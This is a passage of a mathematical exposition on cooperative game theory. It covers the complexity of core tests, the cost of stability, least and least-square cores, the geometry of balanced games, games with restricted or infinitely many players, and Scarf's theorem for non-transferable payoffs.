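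In matching games, a small change in the rules can make the problem hard. A b-matching game limits how many partners each player can have, and a partitioned matching game lets each player own several vertices of the graph. *Partitioned Matching Games for International Kidney Exchange* (2023) uses partitioned matching games to model countries that pool patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor. Each vertex is a patient–donor pair, and an edge joins two pairs that can exchange kidneys.

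| Game | Deciding whether the core is nonempty |
|---|---|
| Assignment game | always nonempty |
| Matching game | polynomial time |
| b-matching, at most 2 partners each | polynomial time |
| b-matching, at most 3 partners each | co-NP-hard |
| Partitioned matching, at most 2 vertices each | polynomial time |
| Partitioned matching, at most 3 vertices each | co-NP-hard |

Aziz and Csáji (2026) note in *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games* that the hard cases remain hard when every edge has weight 1. So a kidney exchange is a hard case even when every transplant counts equally and each country has at most three patient–donor pairs.

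Comparing whole and fractional solutions is no longer an exact test for a nonempty core when players can have several partners. In an example that Benedek and colleagues report, players 1, 2 and 3 can have two partners each and player 4 can have one. The possible partnerships are 12, 13, 14, 23 and 34, each worth 1. The best whole-number plan is worth 3 and the best half-number plan is worth 3½, yet the core contains the payoff division (1, 1, 1, 0).

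Checking whether a particular division is in the core can be hard even when the core is known to be nonempty. In a flow game, each player owns a pipe in a network, and a coalition is worth the amount it can send from a source to a destination through its own pipes. Consider a set of pipes that separates the source from the destination and has the smallest total capacity. Paying each owner in this set the capacity of their pipe gives a division in the core, because everything a coalition sends must cross the set through its own pipes. However, Vazirani cites a proof by Fang and colleagues that checking an arbitrary payoff vector is co-NP-hard. Games of b-matching between two separate groups, such as firms and workers, also always have nonempty cores, but checking a given division is co-NP-complete once players can have three partners.

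For some cost games, even c(N) is hard to calculate. In the travelling salesman game, the players are cities that share the cost of a tour of all of them. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025) cites Okamoto's 2004 proof that deciding whether the core of this game is nonempty is NP-hard.

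## Sharing the total when the core is empty

In the four-player game with v(N) = 95, player 1 and any one or two partners earn 60 together, as do players 2, 3 and 4. The balanced collection {12, 13, 14, 234} has a weighted sum of 100, so v(N) is 5 too small for the core to be nonempty. However the 95 is divided, the shortfalls of these four coalitions, weighted by the same balancing weights, total at least 5.

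Call v(S) − x(S) the shortfall of coalition S under the payoff vector x. For any balanced collection and any efficient x, the weighted payments add up to v(N), so

Σ λ_S (v(S) − x(S)) = Σ λ_S v(S) − v(N).

The right side does not depend on x, so however the players divide the 95, one third of the combined shortfalls of 12, 13 and 14 plus two thirds of the shortfall of 234 equals 5. The players' only options are to remove the shortfall with outside money, choose how to spread it among the coalitions, or stop working as a single group.

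### An outside subsidy

Suppose an outsider wants the players to stay together and offers to add money to v(N) if they do. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, define the cost of stability as the smallest such payment that makes the core nonempty. It equals the smallest total that satisfies every coalition, minus v(N). By duality, that total is the largest balanced sum.

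For the four-player game the cost of stability is 5, and the only stable payments with that subsidy are (40, 20, 20, 20). Every coalition receives at least its worth, so the outsider pays the full 5. This approach assumes that the outsider values cooperation enough to pay for it and can withhold the money if any coalition leaves.

The subsidy can be large. If every coalition, including N, is worth 1, each player must receive at least 1, so the outsider must add n − 1. In a superadditive game with no negative worths, Bachrach and colleagues prove that the subsidy is at most (√n − 1)·v(N). They do this by bounding Λ, the sum of the balancing weights.

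1. In a superadditive game, some balanced collection with the largest balanced sum has no two disjoint coalitions. No coalition is worth more than v(N), so the balanced sum is at most Λ·v(N).
2. Suppose the collection contains a coalition S with at most √n members. Every coalition in the collection contains a member of S, and the coalitions containing any one player have total weight 1. Hence Λ is at most |S|, which is at most √n.
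3. Otherwise every coalition has more than √n members. The weights multiplied by the coalition sizes add up to n, so Λ is less than √n.

Games built from finite projective planes come close to this limit. The Fano game needs a subsidy of 4/3, compared with a limit of about 1.65, and the ratio of subsidy to limit approaches 1 for larger planes. In symmetric superadditive games, the subsidy never exceeds v(N). Bachrach and colleagues state this limit as 2v(N), but their proof shows that 2v(N) is enough for the total payment, including the subsidy.

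Finding the exact subsidy can be much harder than finding out whether one is needed. In a weighted voting game, a coalition wins if its members' weights reach a quota, and the core is empty exactly when no player has a veto, which is easy to check. Suppose the weights are whole numbers that add up to 2K and the quota is K. If the players can split into two groups of weight K, both groups win and the total payment must be at least 2. If they cannot, every winning coalition has weight at least K + 1, and paying each player their weight divided by K + 1 costs only 2K/(K + 1). Deciding whether a given subsidy is enough is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem. Bachrach and colleagues prove that deciding whether a subsidy is enough is coNP-complete.

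They also give a polynomial-time method that approximates the subsidy as closely as desired, and a simple rule that never pays more than twice the least sufficient total. The rule pays each player their weight divided by the quota, or 1 if their weight exceeds the quota. In Aumann's parliament, with weights 3, 2, 2 and 2 and a quota of 5, it pays 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, for a total of 1.8. The least sufficient total is 5/3.

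For cost games, the same calculation shows how much of a bill the players will cover. Suppose a taxi seats two and costs 1, so three people need two taxis, which cost 2. If no pair will pay more than 1, the three together will pay at most 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 must come from elsewhere. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) uses the name "almost core" for the set of divisions that respect every smaller coalition's limit but need not cover the whole bill. When the core is empty, finding the largest total in the almost core is equivalent to finding the cost of stability.

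### An equal cut for every coalition

Without an outsider, the players can accept that some coalitions will receive less than their worth. The ε-core is the set of efficient payoff vectors with

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than N.

Shapley and Shubik introduced the ε-core in 1966 for markets whose traders have nonconvex preferences, where the core can be empty. The least core is the ε-core for the smallest ε for which it is nonempty.

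The Bondareva–Shapley theorem gives this smallest ε. The ε-core is the core of a game in which every coalition except N is worth ε less, and the reduction lowers each balanced sum by εΛ. The smallest ε is therefore the largest value of

(Σ λ_S v(S) − v(N)) / Λ

over all minimal balanced collections except {N}. In the four-player game, the weights of {12, 13, 14, 234} add up to 5/3, so ε = 5/(5/3) = 3. Each of the four coalitions receives 57 instead of 60, which gives the payments (38, 19, 19, 19).

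The number ε can represent a penalty for leaving. *Coalitional Games for Transmitter Cooperation in MIMO Multiple Access Channels* (2012) studies radio transmitters that share a receiver, and proposes that the receiver penalise a departing coalition by refusing to decode signals sent at higher rates. The least core then gives the smallest penalty that keeps everyone together. This assumes that every coalition faces the same penalty, whatever its size. In the four-player game, a penalty of 3 averages 1 per member for coalition 234 but 1.5 per member for a pair.

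The least core payments are lower than the subsidised payments (40, 20, 20, 20) by 2 for player 1 and by 1 for each of the others. If the cut were proportional to a coalition's size, each player would lose 1.25 and the payments would be (38.75, 18.75, 18.75, 18.75). This is the same as paying the subsidy and then recovering it through an equal tax on the players. The equivalence holds in every game because the balancing weights, each multiplied by its coalition's size, add up to n.

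The least core can pay players less than they earn alone, as *Enabling inter-area reserve exchange through stable benefit allocation mechanisms* (2019) points out. In the Dehez and Pacini example with v(N) = 89, player 1 earns 25 alone and players 2 and 3 earn 66 together. These add up to 2 more than v(N), so ε is 1 and every least-core vector pays player 1 only 24. Some definitions prevent this by admitting only imputations, but then the least core does not exist in games without an imputation.

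Bachrach and colleagues show that the cost of stability is at most nε, because paying every player an extra ε satisfies every coalition. The formula for ε also gives a lower bound. Coalitions other than N have at most n − 1 members, so Λ is at least n/(n − 1), and ε is at most (n − 1)/n times the cost of stability. In the four-player game, the cost of stability is therefore between 4 and 12.

The least core is also useful when the core is nonempty, if ε may be negative. It then consists of the core vectors that guarantee every smaller coalition the largest possible margin above its worth. For the contractors with v(N) = 100, ε is −6⅔, and the least core is the centre of the core triangle, (53⅓, 33⅓, 13⅓). *Least cores in energy community games* (2025) derives a formula for the least-core value in this balanced case. *Path coalitional games* (2011) requires ε to be at least 0, so under its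 definition the least core of a balanced game is the core. It also describes the nucleolus, a single payoff vector that lies in the core if the core is nonempty and in the least core otherwise.

### Separate groups

The players may do better by splitting into groups. A coalition structure is a partition of the players into groups, each of which divides its own worth among its members. The core with coalition structures contains the partitions and payments under which every coalition, including those with members from different groups, receives at least its worth.

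This repairs the game of the four companies. The grand coalition earns 100, but the partition {1, 234} earns 120, which is the largest balanced sum. If company 1 works alone and the other three work together, the payments (32, 30, 38, 20) satisfy every group without a subsidy.

Some coalition structure is stable exactly when a partition attains the largest balanced sum. A superadditive game with an empty core never meets this condition, because no partition is worth more than v(N). In the four-player game with v(N) = 95, the players earn at most 60 if they split up, but satisfying every coalition takes 100, so the core with coalition structures is empty.

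An outsider can also subsidise a partition. Bachrach and colleagues show that the subsidy needed is the least sufficient total minus the partition's worth, so the partition that earns the most needs the smallest subsidy. In the four-player game, stabilising {12, 34} would cost 100 − 60 = 40, eight times as much as stabilising N.

The cheapest way to keep one group together may be to pay people outside it too. In three-player majority, suppose the outsider wants to keep players 1 and 2 together. If only they receive money, each must get 1, since player 3 will accept almost nothing to replace either of them. They need 2 in total and their coalition earns 1, so the subsidy is 1. If player 3 also receives ½, the payments (½, ½, ½) give every pair the 1 it could earn on its own, and the subsidy falls to ½.

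Letting the players split into separate groups favours coalitions that would lose something by joining the others, such as company 1. This approach assumes that the groups can work at the same time without affecting one another's earnings, and that nobody needs the grand coalition for other reasons.

### The closest balanced game

The least core lowers every coalition's worth by the same amount, including coalitions that play no part in the conflict. Garcia-Segador and colleagues, in *On the closest balanced game*, allow a different cut for each coalition. They keep v(N) fixed and look for the balanced game v* that minimises

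Σ (v(S) − v*(S))²,

and then take the core of v* as the solution. They call this solution the least square core.

In the four-player game, the cuts must lower the balanced sum of {12, 13, 14, 234} by 5. The cuts with the smallest sum of squares are proportional to the balancing weights, because a cut to a coalition with twice the weight lowers the balanced sum twice as much. The pairs have weight ⅓ and 234 has weight ⅔, so the cuts are c, c, c and 2c, and

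3·(⅓)c + (⅔)·2c = 5,

which gives c = 15/7. Each pair's worth falls by 15/7, to about 57.9, and the worth of 234 falls by 30/7, to about 55.7. The core of the new game is the single point (275/7, 130/7, 130/7, 130/7), or about (39.3, 18.6, 18.6, 18.6).

The table compares this with other ways of sharing the shortfall. The last row minimises the plain sum of the cuts, an alternative that Garcia-Segador and colleagues also mention.

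| Repair | Player 1 | Players 2, 3 and 4, each | Shortfall of 12, 13 and 14, each | Shortfall of 234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 5 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal cut per coalition (least core) | 38 | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal cut per member | 38.75 | 18.75 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Smallest sum of squared cuts | 39.29 | 18.57 | 2.14 | 4.29 |
| Smallest sum of cuts | 42.5 | 17.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

In every row except the first, the shortfall of one pair plus two thirds of the shortfall of 234 equals 5. Among the repairs without a subsidy, player 1 does worst under the least core, while the other players do worst when the sum of the cuts is smallest. Minimising the sum of squared cuts favours player 1 moderately, because 234, the coalition without player 1, has the largest weight and takes the largest cut. If all the balancing weights are equal, the closest game and the least core can agree, as they do for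 the contractors with v(N) = 85, where both cut each pair by 3⅓.

The cuts do not change what a coalition can earn. Players 2, 3 and 4 could still leave and earn 60 instead of 55.7. The method is easiest to justify when the worths are estimates, as with the four companies, whose figures come from a market study. The closest game is then the smallest correction to the estimates that makes a stable division possible. It pays the companies (22.26, 32.64, 29.89, 15.21), which leaves company 1 almost 10 below what it expects to earn alone. The least core pays company 1 even less, 22. Both methods assume that the four must stay together.

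### Finding the closest game

Searching for v* directly means choosing 2ⁿ − 2 worths subject to one inequality per minimal balanced collection. Garcia-Segador and colleagues reduce the problem to finding n payments. If x is in the core of v*, then for every coalition S other than N,

v*(S) = min{x(S), v(S)}.

If x(S) is at least v(S), the worth of S need not change. Otherwise it must fall to x(S), and lowering it further would add to the sum of squares. We therefore look for the efficient payments with the smallest sum of squared shortfalls, where the shortfall is zero for a coalition that receives more than its worth.

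Their algorithm, CLOBIS, works with a family of coalitions that it revises at each step.

1. Start with all coalitions except N.
2. Find the efficient payments that minimise the sum of (v(S) − x(S))² over the current family. This requires solving n linear equations.
3. Replace the family by the coalitions that receive at most their worth under these payments. Repeat step 2 until the family stops changing.

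For the four-player game, the first payments are (46.25, 16.25, 16.25, 16.25), and only 234 falls short. When the family contains only 234, any payments that give player 1 exactly 35 are optimal, and the algorithm picks the shortest such vector, (35, 20, 20, 20). Now 12, 13 and 14 each fall short by 5, and 234 receives exactly 60. These four coalitions form the next family, which gives the payments found above, 275/7 to player 1 and 130/7 to each of the others. The family no longer changes, so the algorithm stops.

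When the algorithm stops, its answer is correct, because the sum of squared shortfalls is convex, so any local minimum is global. But it does not always stop. Garcia-Segador and colleagues give a four-player game in which it returns to an earlier family and endlessly repeats the same steps. Restarting from a random family solves this in practice, and they found such cycles extremely rare with six or more players. With 12 players, a standard quadratic programming method took 179 seconds on average, and CLOBIS took 0.03 seconds. With 20 players, CLOBIS took 14 seconds.

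### The cone of balanced games

A game with n players is a list of 2ⁿ − 1 worths, or a point in (2ⁿ − 1)-dimensional space. The game is balanced if, for each minimal balanced collection except {N}, this point lies on or to one side of a corresponding hyperplane through the origin. The balanced games therefore form a polyhedral cone, so multiplying a balanced game by a positive number keeps it balanced.

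The cone of balanced games contains entire lines, so it has no tip. In an additive game, each coalition is worth the sum of fixed amounts cᵢ for its members, and the core is the single point (c₁, …, cₙ). The negative of an additive game is also additive, so both are balanced. It follows from a result of Kroupa and Studený that every other balanced game comes from an additive game by lowering the worths of coalitions other than N. If x is in the core of v, then v comes from the additive game that gives each coalition S the worth x(S), by lowering each worth to v(S).

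The cone's facets are its flat sides of highest dimension. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda prove in *On the set of balanced games* (2025) that the cone has exactly one facet for each minimal balanced collection except {N}. This is the geometric version of the sharp theorem, since a redundant inequality would not produce a facet. With three players the cone has five facets, and if we ignore additive games, its cross-section is a triangular prism. The two triangular ends correspond to {1, 2, 3} and {12, 13, 23}, and the three rectangular sides correspond to the partitions {1, 23}, {2, 13} and {3, 12}.

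A game's position in the cone determines the dimension of its core.

- **Inside the cone.** Every inequality is strict, so no coalition except N must receive exactly its worth. The core has the largest possible dimension, n − 1.
- **On one facet only.** Let B be the facet's collection. Its balanced sum equals v(N), so every core vector gives each coalition in B exactly its worth, while all other coalitions except N can receive more. Because B is minimal, these are |B| independent equations for n payments, and the core has dimension n − |B|. It is a single point exactly when B has n members.
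- **Where several facets meet.** The core satisfies the equations of all their collections. It is a single point exactly when n of these equations are independent.

Every game on a facet whose collection has n members has a one-point core. This holds even where that facet meets others, because additional equations cannot enlarge the core. For example, the contractors' game with v(N) = 90 is on the facet of {12, 13, 23}. When a game is on several facets, the number of coalitions in their collections does not by itself determine the dimension of the core, because some of the equations may be redundant. With four players, {12, 34} and {1, 234} contain four coalitions between them, but e₁₂ + e₃₄ = e₁ + e₂₃₄, so only three equations are independent and the core is a segment.

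The balanced games with nonnegative worths and v(N) = 1 form a polytope. Garcia-Segador and colleagues show that its corners are the games whose worths are all 0 or 1 and in which some player belongs to every coalition worth 1. There are 19 corners for three players, 471 for four and 162,631 for five.

The average of two corners with one-point cores can have a larger core. In one five-player game, coalitions 13, 14 and 15 are worth 1, so player 1 receives everything. In another, 234, 235 and 245 are worth 1, so player 2 receives everything. In the average of the two games, all six coalitions are worth ½, and both (½, ½, 0, 0, 0) and (¼, 0, ¼, ¼, ¼) are in the core.

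### How often the closest game has a one-point core

When a game is not balanced, the closest balanced game lies on the boundary of the cone of balanced games, so that closest game's core may be a single point. A one-point core determines the division without a further rule.

Garcia-Segador and colleagues estimated how often this happens by simulation. They set v(N) = 0 and drew the worth of every other coalition independently and uniformly between −L and L. For each number of players from three to seven, they drew 5,000 games at each of L = 1, 10 and 100. They kept the few games that were already balanced, for which the closest game is the game itself. In a separate experiment with L = 10, they drew 20,000 three-player games and 50,000 four-player games and recorded where in the cone the closest game lay.

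| Players | Share of games already balanced | Share whose closest game has a one-point core, for L = 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.668, 0.669, 0.688 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.946, 0.941, 0.946 |
| 5 | not reported | 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 |
| 6 and 7 | not reported | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 |

L cannot affect the results in this design. Since v(N) is 0, multiplying all the worths by 10 also multiplies the closest game by 10, so the three figures in each row differ only by chance.

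Balanced games are rare in these samples partly because v(N) is set to 0. Each balanced sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so each inequality holds half the time, and a four-player game must satisfy 41 of them to be balanced. If v(N) were much larger than L, every game would be balanced. Garcia-Segador and colleagues report that other values of v(N) led to essentially the same conclusions about one-point cores, but this cannot hold for values that make most games balanced.

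Balanced games almost never have a one-point core when the worths are random, so including them lowers the three-player figure. Among the unbalanced three-player games, about three quarters had a closest game with a one-point core. The closest game lay on a single facet in 30 percent of the three-player games but only 2 percent of the four-player games. With four players it nearly always lay where several facets meet, which gives more equations and makes a one-point core more likely.

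As the number of players n grows, the share of the cone's facets whose games all have one-point cores approaches 1, because almost all minimal balanced collections have n members. The same holds for faces of every dimension, where a face is the whole cone, a facet or an intersection of facets.

1. If a face contains a game with a larger core, the vectors e_S of the coalitions in its collections lie in a subspace of dimension below n. Such a subspace contains at most half of the 2ⁿ vectors of zeros and ones, which limits the number of these faces to 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n²).
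2. The number of faces with only one-point cores is larger by a factor of roughly 2^(n²), up to smaller terms in the exponent. The proof constructs them by combining collections of n members with partitions into two groups.

The share of faces whose games have a one-point core may differ from the probability that a random game's closest game has one, because the closest games could be concentrated on a few unusual faces. Garcia-Segador and colleagues rule this out by assuming No Excessive Face Probability Concentration, which requires the most likely face to be at most 2^(o(n²)) times as likely as the average face, where o(n²) grows more slowly than n². Under this condition, they prove that the probability of a one-point core approaches 1. In the three-player simulation, the cone has 22 faces and the most likely one, the interior, has probability 0.096, about twice the average. But the condition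 concerns growing numbers of players, and they have not proved that their uniform draws satisfy it. For those draws, the evidence that the probability approaches 1 comes from simulations with up to seven players.

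## Restricted coalitions, infinitely many players and non-transferable payoffs

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem assumes that any group of players can form a coalition, that there are finitely many players, and that players can transfer payoffs to one another. If only some coalitions can form, the core is still nonempty exactly when the game is balanced. The same holds with infinitely many players if the worths are bounded below. If players cannot transfer payoffs, every balanced game still has a nonempty core, but some games with a nonempty core are not balanced.

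### When only some coalitions can form

Laws, distance or a chain of command can prevent some groups from working together. Suppose only certain coalitions, including N, are permitted. The core then requires x(S) ≥ v(S) only for permitted coalitions, and balanced sums may use only these coalitions. Ulrich Faigle proved in 1989 that this core is nonempty if and only if no such balanced sum exceeds v(N). The duality proof still works, because removing a coalition's inequality from the program for payments removes its weight from the dual.

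For example, the contractors' game with v(N) = 85 has an empty core because the balanced collection of the three pairs violates the Bondareva–Shapley condition. If contractors 2 and 3 cannot work as a pair, that collection is no longer available, and the core contains (60, 20, 5).

Restrictions can also make the core unbounded. Suppose only contractor 1 has a licence, so the permitted coalitions are 1, 12, 13 and N. Contractor 1 belongs to all of them, so {N} is the only balanced collection and the core is nonempty whatever the worths are. When v(N) = 85, the inequalities limit contractor 2 to at most 25 and contractor 3 to at most 5, but nothing limits their losses, because neither can leave without contractor 1. The core contains both (55, 25, 5) and (1055, −500, −470).

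By the sign test for balanced collections, a nonempty core is unbounded exactly when some nonzero transfer of money among the players leaves no permitted coalition with a net loss. Here, moving 1 from player 2 to player 1 is such a transfer. If every player may act alone, no such transfer exists.

*Ensuring the boundedness of the core of games with restricted cooperation* (Grabisch, 2011) proposes turning some of the core's inequalities into equalities, and looks for the smallest sets of equalities that make the core bounded. The licence example has two such sets. One requires player 1 to receive exactly 0. Players 2 and 3 must then receive at least 80 and 60, but only 85 is available, so no payoff vector remains. The other requires the pairs 12 and 13 to receive exactly 80 and 60, which leaves only (55, 25, 5). Grabisch solves the problem completely when the permitted coalitions form a distributive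 lattice, which includes families where unions and intersections of permitted coalitions are also permitted. *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013) describes several rules for choosing the equalities, and they can select different coalitions.

### Infinitely many players

With infinitely many players, a list of individual payments may not describe how the total is divided. In a market with a continuum of traders, each trader may receive zero while large groups receive positive amounts. An additive set function μ therefore replaces the payoff vector. It assigns a payment μ(S) to each coalition S, with μ(S ∪ T) = μ(S) + μ(T) whenever S and T are disjoint. It must also be bounded, so there is a constant K with |μ(S)| ≤ K for every coalition S. The core is the set of bounded additive functions with μ(N) = v(N) and μ(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

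The coalitions form a field, so the complement of a coalition and the union of two coalitions are also coalitions. Balanced collections remain finite.

Schmeidler proved in 1967 that if no worth is negative, the core is nonempty exactly when the game is balanced. His definition lets each player's weights add up to at most 1 instead of exactly 1. As in finite games, this makes no difference when no worth is negative. But because there may be infinitely many players, the unused weight is assigned to cells instead of single players. Finitely many coalitions divide the players into finitely many cells, with two players in the same cell if they belong to the same coalitions. All members of a cell have the same unused weight, which can be assigned to the cell because it is itself a coalition. When worths can be negative, only the version with equality is correct, as in the three-player game with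 losses, where v(N) = −35.

In *On Balanced Games with Infinitely Many Players: Revisiting Schmeidler's Result* (2022), Bartl and Pintér use the version with equality and extend the theorem to every game that is bounded below, meaning that every coalition's worth is at least some fixed number. Their proof reduces the infinite game to finite ones.

1. Any core element μ has limited size. If we divide the players into finitely many coalitions, those with negative payments lose at most |L| in total, because their union must receive at least its worth. The sizes of all the payments therefore add up to at most v(N) − 2L.
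2. Choose finitely many of the core's inequalities. The coalitions in them cut the players into finitely many cells. Treat each cell as one player of a finite game. This game is balanced, so the ordinary theorem gives it a core vector.
3. Pay each cell's amount to any one of its members. This defines an additive function that satisfies the chosen inequalities and respects the size limit.
4. The additive functions within the size limit form a compact set, in a suitable topology. Compactness means that if closed conditions can hold together in every finite selection, they can all hold together. Some additive function therefore satisfies all the core's inequalities.

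The lower bound on worths is essential, as an example in *On the Nonemptiness of the Core*, by Cornet and Pintér, shows. The players are the natural numbers, and the coalitions are the finite sets and the cofinite sets, whose complements are finite. Let

- v(A) = |A| if A is finite
- v(A) = −|N∖A| if A is cofinite.

In particular, v(N) = 0. This function is additive. If a finite set A and a cofinite set B are disjoint, adding A to B removes |A| players from the complement, which raises the worth by |A|. Two cofinite sets always overlap, so no other case is difficult. Every balanced sum of an additive function equals v(N), so the game is balanced.

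As in a zero-sum game, v(A) + v(N∖A) = v(N) for every coalition A, so the only possible core element is v itself. But v assigns 1 to each player and 0 to N. The first k players receive k in total, for every k, so v is unbounded and the core is empty.

An upper bound on worths does not help. In Bartl and Pintér's counterexample, no coalition is worth more than 1.5, but the core's inequalities require player n to receive at least 1/n for every n from 2 onward, and the sum of these amounts is infinite.

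Faigle's theorem also fails for infinite games. Suppose the permitted coalitions are {1}, every pair {1, n}, N∖{1} and N, with v({1}) = 2, v({1, n}) = 2 + 1/n, v(N∖{1}) = 0 and v(N) = 2. No balanced sum exceeds 2, yet player 1 must receive exactly 2 and every other player n at least 1/n, so the core is empty. Bartl and Pintér print v(N) = 1, but then the partition {1}, N∖{1} already violates balancedness. They replace balancedness with the stronger condition that the remaining coalitions can be assigned worths that make the whole game balanced and bounded below.

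### Countable additivity

When the set of players is countably infinite, an additive function can assign 0 to every single player and still assign 1 to the set of all players. We can exclude this by requiring countable additivity, which means that the amounts assigned to any sequence of non-overlapping coalitions add up to the amount assigned to their union.

Requiring countable additivity can empty the core. In an example from Bartl and Pintér's paper on the κ-core, the players are the natural numbers, and a coalition is worth 1 if at most one player is missing from it and 0 otherwise. The game is balanced because, in any finite balanced collection, some player belongs to every coalition worth 1, so the weights of those coalitions add up to at most 1. By Schmeidler's theorem, the core therefore contains an additive function. Every additive function in the core gives each player 0, because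 the other players must together receive the full 1. A countably additive function would then give the players 0 in total instead of 1, so the core contains none.

This is a simple game without a veto player, so its core would be empty if there were finitely many players. With n players, the balanced sum that proves this is n/(n − 1), which exceeds 1 but approaches it as n grows, so the violation disappears in the infinite game.

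Schmeidler showed that every core element is countably additive if the worths of coalitions approach v(N) along every growing sequence that eventually includes each player. The example fails this condition because the first k players are worth 0 for every k. Schmeidler left open when at least one core element is countably additive. Yakar Kannai answered this for nonnegative games in 1969, and Bartl and Pintér later answered it with a balancedness condition. Unlike the usual condition, theirs allows sequences of weights that satisfy the balancing condition only in the limit, and it allows N to have a negative weight.

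Both changes matter in the example. For each k, give weight 1 to each of the k coalitions that lack one of the first k players, and weight −(k − 2) to N. The weights total (k − 1) − (k − 2) = 1 for each of the first k players and 2 for every later player, so each player's total is 1 once k is large enough. The weighted sum of worths is k − (k − 2) = 2 for every k, which exceeds v(N) = 1. If N could not have a negative weight, no sequence would prove that the countably additive core is empty.

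### No arbitrage

In November 2026, Cornet and Pintér derived the Bondareva–Shapley theorem for infinite games from a theorem about asset prices. In their model, one of several states will occur tomorrow. A payoff specifies an amount of money for each state, and a pricing rule gives its cost today, where a negative cost is money received. The rule need not be linear, so buying two payoffs separately may cost more or less than buying their sum. An arbitrage is a set of trades that pays zero in every state tomorrow and brings in money today.

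A game becomes a pricing rule if we treat the players as states. A claim on S pays 1 if the state is in S and 0 otherwise, and its price is v(N) − v(N∖S), the amount that S adds by joining last. In the contractors' game with v(N) = 85, claims on the single states cost 45, 25 and 5. A trader can buy all three for 75 and sell the claim on N for 85. The payments cancel in every state and the trader keeps 10, so the prices allow arbitrage.

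When v(N) = 100, the three claims cost 60, 40 and 20, so buying all three costs 120, while selling the certain payment brings in 100. The entries of the core vector (55, 30, 15) are the values of a payment of 1 in each state. No claim costs less than its value, and the certain payment costs exactly its value, 100. Core vectors are therefore linear valuations that never exceed the market price, and balancedness means that no combination of claims allows arbitrage.

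Cornet and Pintér price other payoffs by dividing them into layers, a method known as the Choquet extension. For example, the payoff (5, 2, 0) consists of two claims on the first two states and three on the first state alone. Cornet and Pintér prove that a balanced game gives a pricing rule without arbitrage even when traders can use all these payoffs. A 2025 theorem by Cornet then gives a linear valuation if the prices of small payoffs are bounded above. This condition holds when the game is bounded below.

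This gives a new proof of Bartl and Pintér's theorem. Unlike Cornet's earlier derivation from asset pricing, it does not require the coalitions to be closed under countable unions or the game to have bounded variation, which limits how much its worths can fluctuate. The counterexamples for games show that Cornet's pricing theorem also needs its condition on bounded prices.

### Scarf's theorem

If players cannot transfer money freely, a single number does not describe what a coalition can achieve. Bludov and Musin give the example of two people who work together when only one of them can receive the payment. If the bank charges a fee for each transfer, the partner gets less than the recipient gives up.

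A game with non-transferable payoffs assigns each coalition S a set V(S) of payoff vectors that its members can attain. If they can attain a vector, they can also attain any vector that gives each of them less. A payoff vector is in the core if N can attain it and no coalition can give all its members more. Games with transferable payoffs are the special case in which S can attain every vector with x(S) ≤ v(S).

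The economist Herbert Scarf extended balancedness to these games in 1967. A game is balanced if, for every balanced collection B,

whenever every coalition in B can attain its members' payoffs under x, N can attain x.

**Theorem (Scarf).** Every balanced game with non-transferable payoffs has a nonempty core.

The theorem assumes that each set V(S) is closed and that the payoffs in V(S) that give each member of S at least what they get alone form a bounded set. The balancing weights only determine which collections are balanced, and no longer multiply worths.

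For games with transferable payoffs, Scarf's condition is equivalent to the Bondareva–Shapley condition. The vectors e_S of a minimal balanced collection are linearly independent, so some payoff vector x satisfies x(S) = v(S) for every coalition S in the collection. Then x(N) = Σ λ_S v(S), and N can attain x if and only if this sum does not exceed v(N).

Markets without money are also balanced, and Shapley proves this by averaging bundles, as in markets with money. Utilities need only be quasi-concave rather than concave, meaning that an average of bundles is at least as good as the worst of them, because the proof never adds one trader's utility to another's. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for production problems to be balanced, generalising Scarf's result for exchange economies.

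### Finding a core vector by following a path

Scarf's proof used a path-following algorithm based on the Lemke–Howson method for finding equilibria in two-player games. In 1972, Shapley gave a shorter proof based on labelling the points of a simplex, which is a triangle when there are three players.

1. Choose a large triangle of payoff vectors with one corner per player. At player 1's corner, player 1 has an enormous loss and the others have 0. The other corners are similar.
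2. From each point of the triangle, raise all three payoffs equally for as long as some coalition can still attain its members' payoffs. Label the point with a coalition that can attain the final vector. A point can have several labels.
3. On the side between the corners of players 1 and 2, player 3 starts at 0 and at least one of the others starts with a large loss. That player can get 0 alone, so the payoffs rise by a large amount, and player 3 ends up with more than any coalition can provide. Only 1, 2 and 12 can therefore be labels on this side.
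4. Shapley's covering theorem, known as the K-K-M-S theorem, states that if every side satisfies this restriction, some point has all the labels of a balanced collection.
5. Each coalition in this collection can attain the vector reached from that point, and no coalition can give all its members more. Since the game is balanced, N can attain the vector too, so it is in the core.

Only step 5 uses balancedness. The first four steps apply to any game and lead to what Bludov and Musin call the fractional core, which consists of the payoff vectors that all the coalitions in some balanced collection can attain and that no coalition can improve on. In the contractors' game with v(N) = 85, the fractional core is the single point (50, 30, 10), the payoff vector with the smallest total that gives every coalition at least its worth.

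To prove the covering theorem, Shapley divides the triangle into small cells, gives each cell corner one label, and looks for a cell whose labels form a balanced collection. The search starts at a corner of the triangle, follows a side, and enters the interior through a segment whose labels are balanced for the two players on that side. It then crosses from cell to cell through edges whose labels would be balanced if the last player's weights could add up to less than 1. Every cell on the path has exactly two such edges unless its own labels are balanced, so the path cannot branch or return to an earlier cell. Since there are finitely many cells, the path ends at a balanced one. Repeating the search with ever smaller cells gives a sequence of balanced cells, and a limit point of this sequence has all the labels of a balanced collection.

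The claim that there are exactly two edges can fail when the points representing coalitions line up. Shapley avoided this by replacing each coalition's centre of gravity with a nearby point that gives its members slightly unequal weights. His Lemma 6.3 stated that for three players, no three of the resulting points lie on a line. This is false, because the points for 1, 2 and 12 always lie on the same side of the triangle. Louis Billera noticed the error and helped to repair it. Shapley's 1973 correction makes a weaker claim, only about balanced collections with exactly n members, and the rest of the proof works without change.

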